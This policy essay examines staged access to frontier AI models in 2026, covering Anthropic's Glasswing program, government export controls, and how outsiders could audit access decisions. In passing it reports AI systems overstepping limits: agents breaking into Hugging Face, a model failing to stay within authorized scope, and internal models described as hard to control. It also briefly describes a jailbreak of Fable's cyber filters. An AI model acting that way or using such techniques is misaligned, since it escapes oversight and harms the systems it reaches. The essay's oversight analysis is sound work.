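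Readers did not know how Anthropic would decide that the safeguards were good enough for a general release. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Some readers had expected a much longer wait. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* had just reported that Anthropic would not release models of this class to the general public.

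Anthropic had evidence for its decision. It had worked on the safeguards for months, and outside testers in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of prohibited request. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, so it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough for it to catch. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves Anthropic to decide how slow and costly is enough. If Anthropic had set a standard in April, such as no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours of outside testing, readers could have compared the June results with it and argued about whether the institute's progress counted against release.

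The April announcement also included no conditions for withdrawing access. When Bloomberg reported later that month that outsiders were using Mythos Preview through a vendor, partners had no published rule for whether they could lose access over a similar lapse. For the June group, Anthropic at least required each organization to meet its security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic also took competition into account. In June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. This is a good reason to admit defenders quickly, so that they have time to repair their code, but a poor reason to admit the public, since a rival's careless release doesn't make a company's own filters any stronger. A company can admit defenders sooner in response to news about rivals, but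 still require its own test results before admitting the public.

None of the announcements shows that Anthropic widened access merely to keep up with competitors, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. A company with no published threshold can lower its standard without anyone noticing, and competition puts considerable pressure on it to do so. According to TecAdmin (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November.

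The October change also avoided interrupting the work of people who already depended on a model. Glasswing members moved into the new program without reapproval for the models they were already using, Help Net Security reported. However, they moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. Anthropic had chosen the June group because so many people relied on the members' code, and not every maintainer of important software needs access that permits attacks on a power grid. The company could have let members keep their existing access for a few months while it decided which tier suited each one.

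Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promised every tier access to "new models moving forward". This helps members plan, but it commits Anthropic to giving them models it has not yet tested or even built. Mythos 5.2 was a fairly safe case. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one internal test but was roughly on par with it on Anthropic's other evaluations. If a model were far better at attacking networks, Anthropic should make a new decision about access for each tier, and its promise to members should allow for that.

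The last step in widening access, on 30 November, for the first time let approved customers use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the US export rules for defence technology, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). They still had to apply through the verification program.

Lower prices also widened access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, which is 68% less.

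### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe.

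Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model was good at finding flaws but tended to overstate their severity.

Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 (14%) had been patched. The company expected many more patches, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It may also have missed some patches that were released without an announcement. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

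Businesses repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers may need money and reviewers more than a better model, so a company planning its first stage of access should consider an applicant's ability to repair code as carefully as the code's importance.

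The figures for the whole project are less certain. CNA reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches. That equals about 7% of the number of vulnerabilities found, but one patch can fix several vulnerabilities, and many minor ones may never be patched.

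The partners' total comes from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic estimates that the true impact is at least five times greater. If the project had about 200 members, that would require the members that didn't report to have found, on average, about four-fifths as many flaws as those that did. The estimate may be too high, because organizations that found more flaws have more reason to answer a survey.

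One partner, the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that an analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in 12 days. The firm estimates that the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months, but nobody ran the same review without the model.

Anthropic thus learned from the first stage that repair was the bottleneck, so it moved its support towards fixing flaws and later set up its $35 million open-source fund. But it never made repairs a condition for widening access. When it released Fable 5 to the public 18 days after the May figures, a lot of open-source software probably still had flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Fable's cybersecurity filters were therefore essential to the release.

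### Faster releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". A stage this short can reveal technical faults or a shortage of computing power, but is unlikely to reveal much about misuse, because investigators need time to connect an attack with the model used in it.

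Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted it to selected partners. TecAdmin gives 13 October as its release date. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable model, in late October and opened general access on 10 November. Severe bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so a defender who found a flaw on the first day of the Carbon preview may have barely had time to fix it before the public got the model. Anyone who found one later would still have been fixing it when general access opened.

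OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the decision in its November document on managing frontier risk, saying it needed more time to meet its safety criteria.

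The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so the public waited only about a month longer for an Astra upgrade. TecAdmin notes that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and launched it with tighter safeguards, which the company says restrict some legitimate security research. The short delay could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly or that it accepted more risk the second time. A company that shelves a model should name the test the model failed and publish its successor's result on the same test, so outsiders can tell which happened.

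### Keeping a model inside the company

A staged plan also needs to allow for a model that never gets past the first stage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

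Mills does not name these people, and outsiders can't examine the models, so the claims are hard to check. Exame points out that neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that, to improve security, it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

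Anthropic is right about this. Unreleased models were involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face was an outside company with no access to those models. Withholding a model removes the risk from outside customers but leaves the risks from staff, stolen weights and the model itself. In an access matrix, the developer has refused every row except its own employees. It still has to justify that row, and decide which employees and automated agents may use the model and which systems the model can reach.

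Internal use also gives the company an advantage over everyone else. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Others can check the proof without the model. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, said they had done so. But other mathematicians can't use the model on their own problems, and safety researchers can't study how it behaves.

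An intermediate option is to let outsiders use the model only through products built for particular tasks, as businesses already do with Mythos in Claude Security. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as one approach under consideration for enterprise, scientific and mathematical work. Restricting access this way makes deliberate misuse harder but protects much less against a model that pursues its own goals, because the model would still run on the company's systems and produce work that customers rely on.

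A decision to keep a model internal should therefore have the same parts as any other access decision. The company would record who may use the model and for what, which outside evaluators may examine it, what evidence would justify releasing it, and when it will next review the decision. It should also say what would make it stop using the model itself.

### Notice to people who depend on a model

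Customers build software around a particular model, so they can lose work when a company withdraws it, even if a better model is available. For example, some programs force a model to use a particular tool, such as a database search, before it answers. TecAdmin warns that Fable 5.2 rejects such requests with an error, so a customer moving from an older Claude model may have to rewrite code.

Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which gives customers a year to rely on it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026. Google will instead redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Redirecting keeps a customer's software running, but a customer who missed the notice may not realize why the answers have changed. A shutdown causes an obvious failure, which might be safer for software that sorts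 patients' messages by urgency, because staff would know to read the messages themselves.

Companies should also give notice when they narrow access for one group. OpenAI gave individual members of Daybreak Blue less than a month to move to a business account if they wanted to keep reduced refusals through the API. A researcher in the middle of a project could easily need longer.

A company could promise, for example, six months' notice before it retires a model and 60 days' notice before it narrows a group's access for reasons other than misuse. It could also let people finish urgent work. A partner that had found a serious flaw but not yet fixed it, for instance, might lose direct access to the model but could still request patches through a restricted product.

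A company cannot promise advance notice every time it withdraws access. It has to close a stolen account at once, and it may be ordered to suspend a model, as Anthropic was in June when the US government made it suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can still prepare for a sudden withdrawal by naming a substitute model in advance and letting customers test their software on it. Opus 4.8 already answered the individual requests that Fable 5's filters blocked. The same arrangement could cover the loss of a whole model, if the company were still allowed to offer the substitute.

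## Whether companies or governments should choose who gets access

Until June 2026, AI companies in the United States chose for themselves who could use their models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. A company that publishes an access procedure now has to plan for a government overruling it.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

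On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got it
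- work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult. The order gave the Commerce Department no larger role in reviewing models, but it was Commerce that acted ten days later, under a different legal power.

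That power was export control, which lets the government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

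Anthropic and the administration disagree about the reason. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor, and Anthropic found that other public models could also discover them. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

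Outside experts mostly heard about the evidence second-hand, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic later added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The weakness was real, but the decision to fix it doesn't show that it was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

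On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. His letter, which Axios saw, dropped the licence requirement for organizations on a list called Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that more than 100 US companies and institutions would get access, but could not establish which ones. Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials worried more about unknown users than about what the models could do.

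Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected US organizations that the government had approved.

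### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trusted partners

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, says the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one individually.

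A company still chooses who gets access if it only has to send officials a list of customers, but not if it needs their consent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and he said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad release, which suggests that OpenAI needed consent in practice.

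On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now dictating who could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of them said that company programs such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

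The two accounts can't both be fully right, because the scope of a release includes who receives it. The June order supports the official on one point, since participation is voluntary. It also casts doubt on a CNBC source's claim that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The order gave the clearinghouse only the job of coordinating efforts to find and fix software flaws. If the source was right, the clearinghouse had gained a much larger role in about six weeks.

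Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios could not establish who would qualify as a trusted partner.

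The framework also excludes open models, so a developer that plans to publish its weights faces less scrutiny than one that plans to offer a monitored API, even though published weights can never be taken back.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner program as possibly one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, and said companies were unsure how to get it.

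By December, the government had turned to other subjects. Officials met six companies on 3 December to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set, which concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, not who may use a restricted model. Anthropic had meanwhile opened its verification program to applicants, and it reviews only the top tier together with the government. So the rules for released models had become fairly clear, but most companies that wanted early access to unreleased models still did not know the rules for getting it.

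| Access decision in 2026 | Who had the final say | Criteria that applicants could read |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | General aims only |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, 26 June | The government, according to press reports | None known |
| Early access under the August framework | Unclear | None by September |
| Anthropic's verification program, October | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier | Detailed |

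### Leaving the choice to companies

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can respond to a problem precisely. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It could close one account or block one technique without affecting anyone else's access. The Commerce Department instead used a rule about nationality to deal with a suspected fault in a filter, so American hospitals and banks lost the model too.

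But a company that can respond quickly may choose not to. The administration claims that Anthropic dismissed Amazon's warning. If it did, its ability to respond quickly didn't help until the government stepped in. Outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true without seeing what Amazon sent and how Anthropic replied.

AI companies also have a financial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor that gets such a model early may build products its rivals can't match, so the AI company influences which vendors succeed. The AI company also earns money from a model it considers too dangerous to release to the public, while both Anthropic and OpenAI are considering stock market listings.

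CNBC noted that the early recipients often included major enterprise customers. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because many of those firms own the software that everyone else relies on. Still, in April a rejected competitor had no published criteria for judging whether it had been turned down for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic's October requirements largely fix this for applicants to its own program.

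Responsible access commitments don't give anyone outside a company a say in how it treats other countries. By June, Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. In doing so, an unelected company decided which allied governments could use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

### Leaving it to governments

Governments know things about threats that companies don't. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government has classified intelligence about attackers and understands which systems federal agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. It is also responsible for custom software built for federal agencies, which Glasswing's partners don't cover. Only the government can find and repair flaws in that software.

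Another reason for governments to choose who gets access is that voters can remove a government that gives powerful tools to the wrong people, and legislators can question it. Anthropic itself believes governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

These arguments support letting governments add recipients better than they support letting governments remove them. Knowing that a water company runs vulnerable equipment is a good reason to give it access, but not a reason to remove a software firm that the developer has already vetted. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to complement company programs by negotiating access for agencies and infrastructure operators and helping them use it. The June order similarly directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, but the interventions later that month mainly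 prevented people from getting access.

The government was also already in conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. The government then issued a binding order to Anthropic but only made a request of OpenAI.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. Axios reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on its release since before the Anthropic directive, and its model was not yet on sale. The events fit retaliation and ordinary caution about equally well, and without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell which it was.

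Officials could also show political favour when choosing who gets access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. It offers this as a hypothetical and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The objection would apply equally to a president of the other party.

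Some secrecy is justified because classified tests make it harder for companies to game the benchmarks regulators use, a risk that Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned about in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who is eligible for early access. A hospital that learns it has to prove it runs an emergency department can't use that knowledge to game a cybersecurity test.

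Foreign users did worst under government control. Read literally, the 12 June directive shut out even staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick led talks on expanding access at the G7 summit that month. Other leaders there discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, though Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that they knew they couldn't simply ignore the best models. Seven weeks later, companies still didn't know whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the August framework.

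Officials withdrew access much faster than they restored it. The directive took effect at once, but Anthropic's customers waited 19 days for Fable to return. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such delays would make the United States lose its lead because other countries would not follow its rules. He cited Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely on par with Fable and GPT-5.6. But K3 did much worse than the leading American models in government cyber tests, so his warning is more convincing about lost sales than about security.

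### A public standard

In a paper published by Aspen Digital, Garg and his colleagues reject private discretion altogether, arguing that no single organization should determine advanced access, however well-meaning it is. They propose a set of shared practices called Responsible Advanced Access, which stakeholders would settle in public debate. Existing bodies, such as a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications or groups led by the US standards agency NIST, could convene the work. They don't think this would need a new licensing regime.

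Garg and colleagues take coordinated vulnerability disclosure as their model. In the early years of computer security, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, software makers sometimes denied the flaws existed, and companies often treated researchers as criminals. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University began to bring order in the late 1980s, and its practices gradually became international standards. Standardization also led to legal protection for researchers. Garg and colleagues credit the change to predictable, public rules.

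A standard of this kind would have given Lutnick public criteria for Annex A in June, and a company left off the list could have checked whether it met them. Investors and executives told Axios that they wanted such a standard, and Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

Vulnerability disclosure is an imperfect comparison because a researcher who finds a flaw can publish it if the software maker does nothing, which gives the maker a reason to cooperate. A hospital denied access by Anthropic or the government has no similar leverage. A standard for access would therefore need an appeals process, or a rule that government agencies buy only from developers that follow the standard.

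A standard also wouldn't remove self-interest, since the industry groups that would help to write it include companies that want early access. As Garg and colleagues describe it, the process relies on American institutions, so a British hospital running the same vulnerable software as an American one would have no say in it. A standard might also come too late, because vulnerability disclosure took many years to mature and a restricted model may have open-weight rivals within months. The drafters could save time by agreeing on eligibility and appeals first and leaving technical thresholds to whoever runs the process.

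These events favour dividing the work over any one of the three answers. Companies can see how people use the model, so they should decide on individual applicants, using public criteria. Governments should nominate recipients that companies overlook, and should be able to stop a dangerous release under a law that requires written reasons and allows a court to review them. Anthropic asks for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The June executive order offers none of these protections and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

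### What a company can still promise

Because a government may overrule a company's procedure for deciding who gets access, the company can promise to disclose publicly when this happens and to treat the people affected fairly. Four commitments would cover most of this.

A company could promise to announce any government request or order that changes who can use a model, by the time the change takes effect. Anthropic did this within hours on 12 June, and OpenAI did it at launch. Where the law forbids disclosure, the company would publish what it can once the restriction ends. It could also refuse to sign any voluntary agreement that requires it to hide that a request exists. Officials might then exclude it from some discussions, but it couldn't keep its promise if it agreed to such secrecy.

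The company should state the legal basis where lawful and, above all, make clear whether it had a choice. It can turn down a request, though OpenAI may not have felt free to, having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The company should keep its own access criteria public and tell refused applicants whether it or the government made the decision. This matters most to foreign users, who may lose access because of their nationality and should not have that recorded as suspected misuse. Once the government order ends, the company would restore their accounts without a new application.

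A record of departures would set out, for each one, what the company had planned and what happened instead. For the two June cases, public information would already fill most of each entry.

| Entry | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding export control directive | Voluntary request |
| Original plan | Fable for the public, Mythos for selected partners | Open launch |
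| What happened | Both models offline for everyone from 12 June | Preview for about 20 customers from 26 June |
| How the government assessed recipients | Not public | Not public |
| End of the restriction | Fable back on 1 July; Mythos still limited to approved US organizations | Government approval for a broad launch reported on 8 July |

A company could also prepare to obey an order without cutting off more users than the order requires. If Anthropic had known which accounts belonged to US citizens, it might have kept Fable running for them. But collecting proof of nationality from hundreds of millions of people would intrude on their privacy and make orders against foreigners easier to issue. A better compromise is to collect it only for restricted models, where applicants already prove who they are.

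The record is useful only if its wording is exact, because a company could otherwise blame the government for a commercial choice the company made itself. Each entry should name the office that made the request, so that journalists and legislators can ask that office to confirm it. The entry should also state whether officials could remove names from the list of recipients. OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" did not make that clear.

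## How adherence could be audited

If a company records a request from a government office, a journalist can ask the office whether it made that request. But for most access decisions, the applicant is the only outsider who knows the result, and the applicant can't see how the company treated everyone else. So to find out whether a company follows its procedure, someone has to compare the procedure with the company's records.

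*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether those rules are good enough. A company whose published rule was to admit anyone with an email address could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardized external audits exist.

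### What outsiders can check

| Question | Public material | Internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is in force? | A dated policy and saved copies of earlier versions | None needed |
| Did the company announce its changes? | A changelog or marked-up comparison | Board minutes, for the reasons |
| Did each release have an access decision? | A dated statement of groups, access styles and decision-maker | The evidence and sign-off, with their original dates |
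| Did applicants meet the criteria? | The criteria and total numbers | Applications and the grounds for each approval |
| Did staff make exceptions? | A count | The exception log and related messages |
| Did the company remove misusers? | A count, with causes | Alerts, account logs and the time each removal took |
| Did decision-makers have a stake? | The conflict-of-interest rules | Declarations, investments and sales correspondence |

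Even questions that can be answered from public documents take work. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. For 64% of the significant changes, a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would not have learned both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left these out more often than they left out improvements (70% against 52%). On a more lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, the overall figure was 30% rather than 64%.

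The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. But anyone can compare the files to confirm that companies changed the text of nine documents while keeping the same web address or version number. A watchdog therefore has to save its own copies. Zhu stored each file with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

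The best way to let outsiders track changes to a policy is to publish a redline, a copy that marks every change to the text. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. A promise to publish redlines should also cover help pages, where Anthropic keeps its rules for admitting cybersecurity customers.

### Figures worth publishing

A company could publish six figures every quarter for each tier of a verification program.

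| Figure | What readers could learn | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals by group | Which kinds of applicant rarely get in | Groups may differ in how many qualified people apply |
| Median decision time | How long a typical decided case takes | It leaves out applications still waiting |
| Successful appeals | How often a second look changes the result | Few appeals may mean that applicants expect to lose |
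| Revocations and their causes | Which rules the company enforces | A high number could mean strict enforcement or careless admission |
| Confirmed misuse by approved users | How much harm the company has found among people it vetted | A company that monitors less will confirm less |
| Exceptions to policy | How often staff depart from the criteria | Staff may not record a favour as an exception |

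Approval rates for each group matter more than the overall rate. Suppose a company approves 800 of 1,000 applications, or 80%. It could have approved 720 of 800 applications from firms (90%) but only 80 of 200 from independent researchers (40%). A reviewer can use this gap to decide which refusals to read first, but it doesn't prove bias, because a smaller share of the researchers may have had the required certificates.

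The company should count applicants as well as applications. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, so someone who is approved on the third attempt adds two refusals and one approval to the totals. The company should also publish how many applications have waited longer than its target, because the median decision time covers only decided applications. If it decides 60 of 100 applications in two days each and leaves the other 40 untouched, the median is still two days.

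Companies should report the misuse figure alongside the share of members whose sessions they can examine, since some sessions may not be visible to them. Anthropic, for example, lets some organizations work with no data retention. Reporting that share would help readers judge whether a low misuse figure reflects little misuse or limited monitoring.

Any of these numbers can become less reliable once managers reward staff for improving it. For example, staff could shorten the median decision time by quickly refusing difficult applications. Successful appeals might then rise, so readers should look at the two figures together. The definitions also have to stay the same from quarter to quarter, or the company could report fewer exceptions by relabeling them.

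### The course of a review

The company and the reviewer first agree on the period, models, tiers and routes of access to cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an auditor can correctly approve a company's most visible system but miss a riskier one, such as a preview for partners or a version fine-tuned for one customer. The people who reportedly used Mythos Preview through a vendor had never applied to Glasswing, so a reviewer who read only application files would not have found them. It would be better for the reviewer to start with a list of every account with looser safeguards and trace each one back to an approval.

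The reviewer also needs freedom to follow up on unexpected findings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was limited to seven questions agreed on beforehand. An access review could start with a fixed list, but the reviewer should be able to add to it and report any refusal.

**Turning promises into tests.** Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that someone can test. For a rule that nobody with a stake in an applicant may decide the case, there could be three:

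- each decision-maker signs a declaration of interests
- the approval software locks out sales staff
- a second person checks any applicant in which the company has invested.

The reviewer tests a random sample of controls for each commitment. The definition of a breach should be settled before anyone opens the files, so that neither the reviewer nor the company can adjust it to suit the results.

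Two reviewers should read some of the same files independently, to test whether the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of audit, sets a target of 90% agreement between auditors. That target would be too easy to meet here if most files are clean. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of files at random would agree on about 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). Measuring agreement only on the files that at least one reviewer flagged would be more informative.

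**Gathering evidence.** Homewood and colleagues divide evidence into four types: structural, procedural, operational and technical. A reviewer may need all four, because a flawed approval can look sound on the first two alone. For example, structural evidence, such as the policy and an organization chart, shows who was supposed to decide, and procedural evidence, such as the application file, contains the certificates and a signature. But in an interview, which is operational evidence, the employee who signed might explain that a sales manager had called twice that morning. Technical evidence, such as the account log, might show that the customer had access two days before the signature.

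How much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals depends on what the audit is checking. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a response to a different input as the real one.

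The first two tests used small models built for the study, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a company. But they suggest that the access an auditor needs should be decided question by question. Checking whether a program treats small firms fairly requires many decision records and probably no model weights, while an auditor who wants to confirm that each tier has the filters the company describes needs to test live accounts.

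If the company can't produce a file or refuses to without a good reason, the reviewer should count that failure against the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend such adverse inferences, which are established practice in financial auditing. If the reviewer replaced the missing file with another, a company could hide its worst cases by losing them.

It would make sense for a large accounting firm and an AI evaluator to review adherence together. According to Homewood and colleagues, the large accounting firms have experience with compliance and sensitive information but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know AI but have not done compliance reviews. Access reviews could also create conflicts of interest, because many big professional firms sell security services and may want restricted models for themselves. No firm should review a program that it belongs to,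 has applied to or resells.

An evaluator's other business ties to the company it assesses also matter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

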